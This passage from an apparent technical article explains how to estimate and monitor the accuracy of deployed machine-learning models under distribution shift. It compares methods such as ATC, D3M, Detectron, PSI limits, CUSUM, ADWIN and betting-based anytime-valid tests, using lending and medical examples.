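These estimates depend on the scores being calibrated for current cases, and drift can erode that calibration, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out. Suppose forgers get hold of real payroll software. The mix of payslips looks the same and the model gives the same scores, but more of the genuine-looking payslips are forged. Of the 100 payslips with 90% confidence, the model now gets only 70 right. Its true accuracy has fallen to 130 out of 200, or 65%. The formula uses only the scores, so the estimate is still 75%. Similarly, after the region's largest employer closed, the lender's estimate would have stayed at 3.2 defaults per 80 loans while the real number rose to 8.8.

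Neural networks also tend to be overconfident from the start, so engineers usually calibrate the scores on labelled data first. One correction for all classes may not be enough, because a model trained mostly on one class tends to be overconfident about that class and underconfident about rare ones, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. In tests covering 6,572 settings, it cut the estimation error on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods. They mainly tested changes in how images were taken, such as a different scanner. Separate corrections would not have helped with the forgers, because the reference data do not include them.

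### Average thresholded confidence

A cruder use of the scores often works better. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which involves two steps:

1. On labelled reference cases, choose a cut-off t so that the share of cases with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy.
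2. On current cases, use the share with confidence above t as the estimated accuracy.

The payslip model was right on 94.8% of its reference payslips. Suppose 94.8% of them also had a confidence above 73%, which makes 73% the cut-off. If only 90% of this month's payslips are above 73%, the estimated accuracy is 90%. This estimate can be correct even if the payslips below the cut-off aren't the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the number below the cut-off equals the number of errors.

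The method can work with badly calibrated scores, as long as the share of cases above the old cut-off keeps tracking accuracy. Garg and colleagues proved that it does in a simplified setting, where a model relies partly on a misleading clue and that clue becomes less common. They also found that, even in this setting, the estimate is too high if the reliable clue covers a narrower range than before.

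### Importance weighting

Importance weighting starts from older cases with known outcomes. An analyst counts each one more or less heavily, so that together they resemble the current cases:

weight of a case with inputs x = P_current(x) ÷ P_reference(x)

When the lender advertised on a debt-advice website, the share of applicants with high debt rose from 20% to 50%. To match the new mix, each earlier low-debt applicant gets a weight of 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625, and each earlier high-debt applicant a weight of 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5. The lender's decisions were right for 96% of low-debt applicants and 12% of high-debt applicants, so the weighted accuracy is 54%. The weighted default rate is 8.0%. Both figures match what would happen under covariate shift. Every score is still right, but accuracy falls this far because the lender now refuses many more people who would have repaid.

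The method assumes that people with the same inputs carry the same risk as before, which Leest and colleagues describe as a common assumption in this field. It would have missed the employer's closure, since the mix of applicants did not change and every weight would have been 1. It also needs past outcomes for every kind of applicant the lender now sees, so it can't estimate errors for high-debt applicants if the lender has never lent to any.

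Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier. In the debt-advice example, 1,000 older applicants give about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. The loss is far greater for rare cases. If one in 1,000 older applicants was a freelance driver and one in ten is now, each driver gets a weight of 100, and a tenth of the estimate may depend on a single person. Newer methods try to limit these problems. In experiments with linear models and changes in only a few inputs, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.85 for its method, compared with about 0.14 for older ones. The older methods did worst when performance had changed a lot.

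Under label shift, the analyst weights by outcome instead. If the default rate has doubled, each past defaulter counts twice, and each past payer counts slightly less than once. The analyst has to decide which kind of shift has occurred before choosing the weights.

### How close the estimates come

Garg and colleagues compared these methods by estimating accuracy on shifted datasets with the labels hidden, then checking the estimates against the true accuracy. They weighted cases by the model's confidence rather than by all the inputs. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the original data.

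| Current data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, newly collected | 6.9 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Small photographs, artificially distorted | 11.9 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Non-living objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 31.5 | 20.1 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but an error of 20 points is too large to be useful. In the last row, the classifier was trained on some members of each broad class and tested on others. For the lender, the equivalent would be payslips from a country new to the model. An estimate that has been accurate through months of ordinary change could therefore become inaccurate when a new kind of input arrives.

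In a more realistic test, Flühmann and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers for three conditions on each of three public collections and applied them to the other two. On new images from the same collection, the methods estimated accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points on average. On images from another collection, the average error was about 5 points, which is too large for a hospital to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%. Average confidence also gave very poor estimates of the share of flagged patients who had the condition. A version of ATC with separate cut-offs for positive and negative answers worked best overall.

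The researchers then varied how common one condition was, from 5% to 95% of patients, and every method gave poor estimates. The pneumonia software described earlier shows why. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, 47% of those it flags have the disease, but when 20% do, the figure is 67%. If the hospital attached a confidence of 47% to every flag during validation, its estimate would stay at 47% even after the true figure rose to 67%. Flühmann and colleagues recommend using such estimates alongside tests that detect a shift and identify its type.

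### Looking for models that disagree

Another group of methods compares the deployed model's answer for a new case with the answers of other models that fit the training data equally well. If the answers differ, the training data don't determine which is right, so the deployed model's answer is less reliable.

The simplest disagreement method trains the same kind of model twice from different random starting points and uses the share of cases on which the two differ as the estimated error rate. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by 4.8 percentage points on newly collected photographs and by 17.9 on product reviews. Two models trained in the same way can easily make the same mistake, and the method does not count those cases as errors.

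*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method that trains up to five new classifiers to disagree with the deployed model on as many new cases as they can while still giving the right answers on the original training data. With n new cases, each disagreement counts for 1/(n + 1) and each correct answer on a training case counts for 1, so disagreeing on every new case counts for less than getting one more training case right. An engineer repeats the process on batches of familiar cases to learn how much disagreement is normal. If the classifiers manage to disagree much more often on the new cases, the training data do little to constrain predictions on them, and Detectron raises an alert.

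Detectron works with neural networks and with decision trees, which are common in lending. However, each check requires more training and access to the original data, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records on the machine that runs the model.

### How D3M works

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which moves the work to before deployment. The last layer of an ordinary neural network turns its internal representation of a case into one raw score per class. D3M's last layer instead produces a bell curve for each score, showing how much that score could plausibly vary. Engineers train the network on labelled cases, and the deployed model gives the class with the highest average probability.

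Next, the engineers measure how much disagreement is normal. They take a batch of m familiar cases that the model did not train on, for which they need no labels. A program draws raw scores from the bell curves and picks an answer for each case, which gives one alternative set of answers for the whole batch. It repeats this K times and keeps the largest disagreement with the deployed model:

φ = maxₖ (number of cases on which set k differs from the deployed model) ÷ m

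In the paper's experiments, K was 5,000. The program calculated φ for 1,000 batches, which gave 1,000 examples of normal disagreement.

Once the model is in use, the program calculates φ in the same way for each new batch of m cases and raises an alert if φ reaches the 90th percentile of the normal values. Suppose the lender uses batches of 50 payslips and the 90th percentile is 0.36. If one of the alternative sets differs from the deployed model on 21 payslips in a batch, φ is at least 0.42, which triggers an alert. By design, about one in ten batches of familiar payslips would also trigger an alert.

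### Detection rates and false alarms

Both papers used three public datasets on which a model's accuracy is known to fall. The heart-disease models were trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The photograph classifiers were tested on a newly collected version of their original test set. The pathology models were tested on detecting cancer in lymph node slides from a hospital that was not in their training data. The table shows how often each method raised an alert. The last column shows results for KS tests on the model's scores, the method that did best in the early image tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

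| Data | New cases | D3M | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | KS tests on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 45% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 100% | 46% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 35% | 7% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% | 12% |
| Pathology | 10 | 89% | 97% | 97% | 16% |
| Pathology | 50 | 99% | 96% | 100% | 87% |

Entropy here measures how evenly the models' combined probabilities are spread over the classes. Detectron's entropy version compares the entropies of new and familiar cases. It was usually the most sensitive version, but D3M's comparison doesn't include it.

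Even against the weaker version, D3M had the advantage of being allowed false alarms on up to 10% of familiar batches, while Detectron's figures come from tests set at 5%. D3M's settings were also chosen partly by how well they detected the shift being tested, and only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data were counted. A lender can check its false-alarm rate in advance, but it can't tune a monitor on a change that hasn't happened yet. D3M's detection rates would therefore probably be lower in ordinary use.

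D3M was also erratic with small batches. With 20 heart patients, it detected the change only 25% of the time, less often than with ten, and the rate varied widely between runs. With 200 cases, it detected at least 99% of the changes in all three datasets. A lender that receives 1,000 payslips a day can easily collect 200, but a small clinic might prefer Detectron despite the extra computation.

The researchers used hospital data to test D3M's other aim, which is to raise no alarm when drift does no harm. The data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the task was to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on patients admitted before mid-2017 and tracked its performance in half-year periods up to 2021. Performance hardly changed, and D3M kept a low false-alarm rate, unlike some of the ordinary drift tests. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52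 and tested it on growing shares of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and every other method detected the change. It was easy to detect because the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

Collecting more cases doesn't always improve D3M's detection rate. The paper proves that if the alternative answers can differ from the deployed model's as much on familiar data as on new data, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. This is more likely when the deployed model was poorly trained.

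### Why some harmful changes are undetectable without labels

None of these methods would have caught the employer's closure, and no future method of this kind could. Imagine two versions of the lender's region. In one, the employer stays open and 4% of low-debt borrowers default. In the other, it closes and 11% do. The application forms are the same in both, so the model gives the same scores. A monitor without labels receives only the forms, the scores and the older data, which are also the same. However it processes them, it must raise an alert equally often:

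P(alert | employer closes) = P(alert | employer stays open)

If the lender limits false alarms to 5%, it will detect the closure 5% of the time, no matter how many more applications it receives.

Garg and colleagues proved that knowing the old distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs exactly is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. We must also make assumptions that leave only one possible P(y|x) for that data. If two remain, they must differ for some inputs, and some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other, so no method can work for every type of shift. For example, the lender's small rise in high-debt applicants fitted both covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, 4% of the approved loans default, and under label shift, 8.1% do, so a method that gives the right answer in one case must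 give the wrong answer in the other.

Solozobov used 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 11 years to show that label-free measures miss changes that affect only outcomes. Altering the inputs changed the population stability index of the features by up to 1.84. None of the four label-free measures changed in any period when only the default labels were altered. This was inevitable because the measures never use the labels, but it is a useful test of the belief that combining enough indirect signals will make up for missing outcomes.

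*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free methods assume changes in the inputs and changes in what those inputs mean often happen together. A recession, for example, makes borrowers riskier and also changes who applies for loans. The assumption seems reasonable for many changes, but relying on it gives weak protection against fraud, because forgers have every reason to make their payslips look ordinary.

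### Testing the assumptions with a few labels

Each method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that something has stayed the same. A random sample of current cases with known outcomes can test that assumption.

| Method | What must still hold | What to check in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The scores are calibrated for current cases | Whether errors are as common as the scores imply |
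| ATC | Accuracy equals the share of cases above the old cut-off | Whether the two percentages match |
| Importance weighting | Cases with the same inputs carry the same risk, and no kind of case is new | Whether similar cases turn out as they used to |
| Detectron and D3M | The right answer for a given input has not changed, and alternative models differ where the deployed one fails | Whether errors are rare where the models agree |

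Other methods make different assumptions about what can change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents one that allows the outcomes and a few inputs to shift together, as long as the other inputs keep the same relationship to them.

The sample can be fairly small if the change is large. Suppose the label-free estimate of the payslip model's error rate is 5%, and staff phone the employers for 180 randomly chosen payslips. If the estimate is right, they should find about nine errors. If the lender investigates whenever they find 15 or more, it will detect a doubling of the error rate to 10% about four times in five, with a false alarm less than one time in 20. With only 50 payslips, a doubled rate would give about five errors instead of 2.5, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

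The lender can make more of its phone calls about payslips with low confidence or those on which models disagree, since errors should be more common there, but some of the sample has to come from payslips with high confidence. *Time to Retrain?* warns that choosing cases by a particular measure makes a method vulnerable to changes in the data and the model. If the lender checked only doubtful payslips, for instance, the forgeries made with real payroll software would never enter the sample. In the error estimate, each group must count in proportion to its share of all payslips.

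Labels can correct the estimate as well as test it. If the scores imply a 5% error rate across 10,000 payslips, but the error rate in the labelled sample is three percentage points higher than the scores for that sample imply, the corrected estimate is 8%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) bases an alarm on a similar combination of labels and predictions.

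A lender cannot get the label for a loan by making a phone call. Until borrowers start missing payments, the lender's best source of information about the employer's closure is a loan officer who reads the local news.

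## Setting alarms for checks that never stop

Most of the checks so far are run once, for example to see whether this month's applicants differ from last year's. A lender that automates them runs them every day for years. Even a sound test will then give false alarms, which are alerts when nothing that matters has changed. Staff who have investigated many false alarms may ignore a real one. Requiring stronger evidence before an alert reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the time from a harmful change to the alert.

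### How false alarms add up

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the lender runs one such test a day, each on new applicants, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Testing more inputs makes this worse. Suppose the lender tests 14 features (input variables) whose results are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

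With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 14 features is tested at a significance level of 5%/14, or about 0.36%, which keeps the daily chance of a false alarm to about 5%. The lender would still have about 1.5 false-alarm days in every 30, because the correction accounts for the number of features but not the number of days. Correcting for a year of daily tests as well would lower the level to about 0.001% per test. This correction can't be applied to a monitor with no end date, because there is no fixed number of days to divide by.

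Ba recommends the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for monitoring many features. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 5% × k/K, and flags the first k features. If three of the lender's features have p-values of 0.2%, 0.6% and 1.0% and the rest are above 20%, Bonferroni flags only the first, but Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three. The procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, which helps staff find the inputs that have changed. But when nothing has changed, every flag is false, and the lender gets a false alarm on up to 5% of days.

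Adding each day's cases to one growing sample doesn't solve the problem either. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated streams of yes-or-no outcomes and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound on the average, with a 10% chance of error. When they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as data arrived, it soon had been wrong at least once in more than 10% of streams. They then divided the 10% among successive looks, giving later looks smaller shares. This limits false alarms, but it made the bound looser and so slower to reveal a real change. The correction ignores the fact that successive looks share most of their data.

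### How much PSI varies by chance

The population stability index (PSI) has a different problem: its usual alarm limits, such as 0.2, ignore the number of cases. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, write the chi-square approximation described earlier in a form that shows how much PSI varies when nothing has changed. With n current cases, m reference cases and B bins:

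PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × (a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom)

The average of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so with ten bins, 50 cases a day and a very large reference set, the average PSI is 9/50, or 0.18. This is close to the alarm threshold of 0.2, which any one feature crosses on about 35% of ordinary days.

The same formula gives a better limit. For 14 features with ten bins each, and a 5% chance of any false alarm per day, the limit is 24.5 × (1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of cases being checked and m is the number in the reference set. With a large reference set, the limit is 0.49 for 50 cases and 0.025 for 1,000. The 1/m term matters when the reference set is small. Ba calculates that when both samples are the same size, leaving out 1/m raises the false alarm rate of a five-bin test from the intended 5% to about 31%.

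Karasan and Hekimoğlu compared samples of 200 to 1,000 cases drawn from identical distributions, using limits meant to give 5% false alarms. The actual rate for PSI was between 3.9% and 6.4%. They recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected cases in every bin. If the data fall short of either minimum, the lender can find the limit by simulation, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* describes. A program draws thousands of artificial batches from the reference shares, calculates PSI for each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

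A limit based on chance alone becomes too sensitive when there are many cases. In an example from the same review, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but few lenders would want an alert about so small a change. A large lender should also apply the minimum tolerated change described earlier, and send an alert only when a result crosses both limits.

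### An experiment with no drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms directly. He took a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features, drew a random batch from it for each of 30 simulated days, and compared each batch with the reference data. Nothing had changed, so every alert was false. The table compares his PSI results, averaged over five runs, with the counts expected from the formula if the 14 features are independent.

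| Cases per day | Average PSI by formula | Chance that one feature passes 0.2 | Expected alarm days in 30 | Singh's alarm days in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.6 |

In both columns, false alarms disappear as batches grow, but Singh's counts fall only at much larger batch sizes. The formula understates PSI a little in small samples, which is why some of the false-alarm rates that Karasan and Hekimoğlu measured were above 5%. But this error is far too small to turn 6.7 alarm days into 29. Rare categories may be responsible, since a bin that is empty on a given day can push PSI very high. Correlated features would lower the number of alarm days, so they can't explain the excess.

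Singh's results for the other tests have more serious problems. He gives the Bonferroni level for 14 features as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036, while 0.05/7 is about 0.007. He writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in the runs without drift, the corrected and uncorrected results are identical for every test at every batch size. Two of the three tests, including maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needed no correction because they compare all the features at once.

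If all 14 features were independent and continuous, the uncorrected KS tests should have given alarms on about 15 of the 30 days. Singh reports an average of at most 0.4 alarm days. The KS test is less likely to give an alarm on features with few distinct values, but even one continuous feature tested at 5% should produce about 1.5 alarm days. The software may have applied a correction in both sets of runs.

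This experiment shows that a fixed PSI limit fails with small batches, which also follows from the formula. The paper's advice to use at least 200 cases depends on the number of bins and features, and its results are not reliable evidence about the Bonferroni correction. A low false-alarm count alone doesn't make a test good, since MMD gave few false alarms in Singh's runs but missed nearly all the changes he made to people's ages.

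### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have long faced the same problem when they check samples from a production line. Their standard tool, the control chart, plots a measurement over time with a limit about three standard errors from its normal level. Suppose the lender's staff check 100 randomly chosen payslips each week by phoning the employers, and the payslip model normally gets 5% of them wrong. The expected count is five errors, with a standard error of 2.2, so the limit is about 11.5 and the lender investigates any week with 12 or more errors.

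A control chart judges each week separately, so it is slow to detect a modest but lasting rise. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in week t. The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count the lender wants to detect. With k = 7, a typical good week lowers the sum by two, though never below zero, and a doubled error rate raises it by about three a week. If the lender sets the alarm at 6, weeks with 9, 8 and 10 errors trigger it by raising the sum from 0 to 2, 3 and then 6, although no single week reached 12 errors.

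| Rule | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a rise to 8% | Average weeks to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more errors in a week | 234 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| CUSUM with k = 7, alarm at 6 | 229 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

The two rules give false alarms about equally often, but CUSUM is faster, especially for the smaller rise. For a sudden jump to 20% or more, either rule would usually give an alert within a week.

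The calculations assume that errors are independent and that the normal error rate is exactly 5%. If the rate were really 6%, the 12-error rule would give a false alarm about every 60 weeks instead of every 234. A lender that estimated the normal rate from a few hundred payslips could easily be off by one percentage point.

### DDM and ADWIN

Two popular methods in machine-learning software learn the normal level as they go. The drift detection method, or DDM, tracks the error rate p over all n outcomes since it started, along with its standard error:

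s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose the model has been wrong on 50 of 1,000 checked payslips, its best record so far. Then s_min is 0.69 percentage points and the alarm limit is about 7.1%. If the error rate doubles to 10%, DDM needs about 400 more payslips to reach the limit. If the model had kept its 5% error rate for 10,000 payslips, DDM would need about 960, because it averages the recent errors over a longer record. DDM can also give a false alarm after a chance run of few errors, since an unusually low p_min lowers the limit.

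ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with the old record by discarding it. It keeps a window of recent outcomes and tries different ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and drops the oldest outcomes. In its simplest form, with W outcomes in the window and an allowed error probability of δ, the limit is:

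ε = √[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4W/δ)]

With 10,000 older payslips, 1,000 newer ones and δ = 5%, the limit is 8.7 percentage points, so ADWIN would miss a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. A refined version would detect the rise because it accounts for the low variance of rare errors, which lowers the limit to about 4.8 points.

Farran points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) that neither DDM nor ADWIN guarantees a low false-alarm rate over an unlimited period. DDM's limits are rules of thumb. ADWIN bounds the chance of error within a single window, but the number of implicit tests keeps growing as data arrive.

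### Betting against the model

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter how often or how long one checks. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the model has got worse. As long as it hasn't, the odds are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. If the capital grows large anyway, the model has probably changed.

For the payslips, the claim under test is that the error rate is still 5%, and the gambler bets that it has risen to 10%. Each checked payslip multiplies the capital by the ratio of the two probabilities:

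- If the model was wrong, the factor is 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2.
- If the model was right, the factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947.

At a true error rate of 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is below 5%, the gambler loses on average. Statisticians call such a factor an e-value.

The lender raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If three of the first 20 payslips are wrong, the capital is 2³ × 0.947¹⁷, or about 3.2. If eight of the first 60 are wrong, it is 15.4. An error on the next payslip would then double the capital to 30.8 and trigger the alarm.

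The limit works because nobody can beat fair odds by choosing when to stop. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1 unit, bet on models that haven't changed, and stop if they reach 20. Their average capital can't exceed 1, but it would if more than one in 20 gamblers reached 20. The chance of ever giving a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. The lender can check for an alarm after each payslip, once a month or whenever it is worried, without correcting for repeated checks.

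The method can also monitor many features at once. The lender can give 14 gamblers 1/14 of a unit each and add up their capital. The limit of 20 still holds for the total, even if the features are related. But if only one feature changes, its gambler must multiply their money by about 280 instead of 20 to reach the limit, which takes nearly twice as many cases.

After a long good period, the gambler is slow to detect a rise in errors. At an error rate of 10%, a gambler who has just started needs about 145 payslips on average to reach 20. After 1,000 payslips at 5%, the capital will typically have shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of a unit, and the gambler will then need about 950 payslips at 10% to reach 20. CUSUM adds up almost the same evidence on a logarithmic scale, but it avoids this delay because it can't fall below zero. However, wiping out the losses gives up the guarantee that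 a false alarm will probably never happen.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar compromise. The lender starts a new test with every outcome and raises an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ outcomes. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 payslips, so the lender would need a much smaller δ. With δ at one in 50,000 and 100 payslips a week, false alarms would come at most about once every ten years on average, and a new test would take about 520 payslips to detect a doubled error rate.

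### Testing for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply these ideas to the model's losses, so that a change in the data causes an alert only if it makes the model worse. The user chooses what to measure, such as the error rate or the Brier score, and how much deterioration to tolerate. The method then has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the old error rate, using labelled reference cases.
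2. After each new labelled case or batch, calculate an anytime-valid lower bound on the error rate since monitoring began.
3. Give an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the upper bound on the lender's old error rate is 6% and the lender tolerates an increase of two percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the new error rate passes 8%. The chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. Unlike the control chart, this method allows for uncertainty about the normal error rate. It also allows the new data to keep drifting.

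In one experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network on handwritten digits and then fed it altered digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger an alarm. Moving them within the image did, although to a person this looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible answers for each small photograph, and the sets were built to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The researchers added fog at three strengths and tolerated a five-point fall. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A test for drift alone could have raised an alert for all of these changes.

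The method needs labels, though they can arrive late or in batches. It also averages over the whole period since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm. If the payslip model has a 5% error rate for the first 10,000 checked payslips and 10% after that, the overall average would take another 6,667 payslips to pass 7%, even with no statistical uncertainty. The lender should restart the test from time to time and count each restart as another chance of a false alarm.

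### Monitoring calibration continuously

A model's confidence scores can become less accurate while its error rate stays the same. Farran's method, PITMonitor, tests for changes in calibration. For example, a model might predict how much money a lender will recover from a borrower who defaults, giving a probability for every possible amount. When the real amount is known, PITMonitor records the probability the model had given to that amount or less. If the model gave a 30% chance of recovering 2,000 or less and the lender recovers exactly 2,000, the recorded value is 0.30. For a calibrated model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

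PITMonitor ranks each new value among all the earlier ones. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely. If new values start to cluster, the method bets that the next rank will fall where recent ones have. A change could begin at any time, so the initial stake is divided among betting strategies that start at different times. The first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and so on, which adds up to 1. A model that has always been badly calibrated causes no alarm, because PITMonitor tests only for changes in calibration.

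Farran simulated 10,000 streams of data, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. Sudden and gradual changes affected all the inputs, while local changes began in part of the data and spread. The table gives results for three of the eight methods he compared.

| Method | False alarm before the change | Average delay, sudden change | Average delay, gradual change | Average delay, local change |
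|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

ADWIN was faster than PITMonitor in all three cases and gave fewer false alarms. Each detected the change in every stream where it had not already given a false alarm, whereas DDM detected only 22% of the local changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDM, which needs outcomes marked right or wrong. Farran counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median for the training data, so about half the predictions counted as wrong even before the change.

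A test with 2,500 stable outcomes can't show the advantage of PITMonitor's guarantee. ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate could rise over a longer period, and ADWIN may miss a loss of calibration that leaves the average error unchanged. But these results favour ADWIN for a lender that checks a few thousand payslips a year and can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

Farran also lists several weaknesses of PITMonitor. It gives an alarm even when calibration improves, so someone must check which way the values have moved. It can miss a brief change or one that follows a long stable period, because the new values gradually become part of the history it compares them with. The guarantee assumes that the recorded values are independent and keep the same distribution as long as nothing is wrong, so a regular seasonal pattern could cause extra false alarms. Farran tested it on predictions of a quantity,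 so its performance on yes-or-no outcomes, such as loan default, is unknown.

### Making a few labels go further

All the methods that track harm need labels, and the lender pays for each phone call. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends the approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas by adding predicted labels, which can come from a second model or from the deployed model itself. In its simplest form, the method corrects the predicted error rate with labelled cases, as in the earlier payslip example:

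error rate = predicted error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − predicted error rate) on labelled cases

Suppose a second model disagrees with the payslip model on 7% of this week's unlabelled payslips. Among the 100 payslips that staff checked, the payslip model was wrong on 6%, but the second model disagreed with it on only 5%. The disagreement rate was one point lower than the error rate, so we add one point to the 7% and estimate an error rate of 8%. If the second model is good, chance affects both figures for the checked payslips in similar ways, so the difference between them varies less than the error rate measured on those payslips alone.

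The estimate is right on average even if the second model is inaccurate. The full method multiplies both predicted error rates by a weight, set from recent data so that poor predictions count for less. It then computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the running average and raises an alarm by the same rule as before. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the predictions.

In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. An image classifier was given increasingly noisy photographs, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method gave an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for the method using labels alone. A method without labels gave no alarm in the period tested. In a second experiment, a language model was given increasingly difficult questions. Its average error passed the permitted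 level at step 280. The combined method gave an alarm at about step 500, and the method using labels alone at about step 530.

The predictions cut the detection delay by a useful but modest amount, about 20% in the first case and 12% in the second. In both cases, the system was still past its limit for at least 160 steps before the alarm. The experiments also generally allowed a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, which many organisations would find too high. Better predictions led to earlier alarms. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the predicted labels and at step 509 when a much smaller model did. Poor predictions can make detection slower than using labels alone, because adding them widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bound.

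### Choosing the limit from its costs

A significance level of 5% is a convention, and the lender can do better by comparing what false alarms and delay cost. For a weekly check:

yearly cost = F × 52/T₀ + r × C × T₁

Here F is the cost of a false alarm, T₀ is the average number of weeks between false alarms, r is the number of harmful changes per year, C is the weekly cost of an undetected harmful change, and T₁ is the average number of weeks to detect one. Raising the limit increases both T₀ and T₁.

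Suppose a false alarm costs the lender 10,000 in staff time, a doubled error rate costs 20,000 a week, and such a doubling happens once every two years. The table shows the formula's results for the CUSUM with k = 7.

| Alarm limit | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a doubling | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | 2.0 | 9,100 | 19,700 | 28,800 |
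| 5 | 114 | 2.3 | 4,500 | 22,900 | 27,400 |
| 6 | 229 | 2.6 | 2,300 | 26,200 | 28,500 |

A limit of 5 costs least, though the totals differ by only about 5%. This small difference is reassuring because the lender can only guess how often harmful changes will happen. If each week of delay cost 60,000, a limit of 4 would be cheaper than 5. After several false alarms, staff may investigate the next alert less carefully. The formula leaves out this effect, which is hard to measure. A lender that has seen this happen should use a higher value for F.

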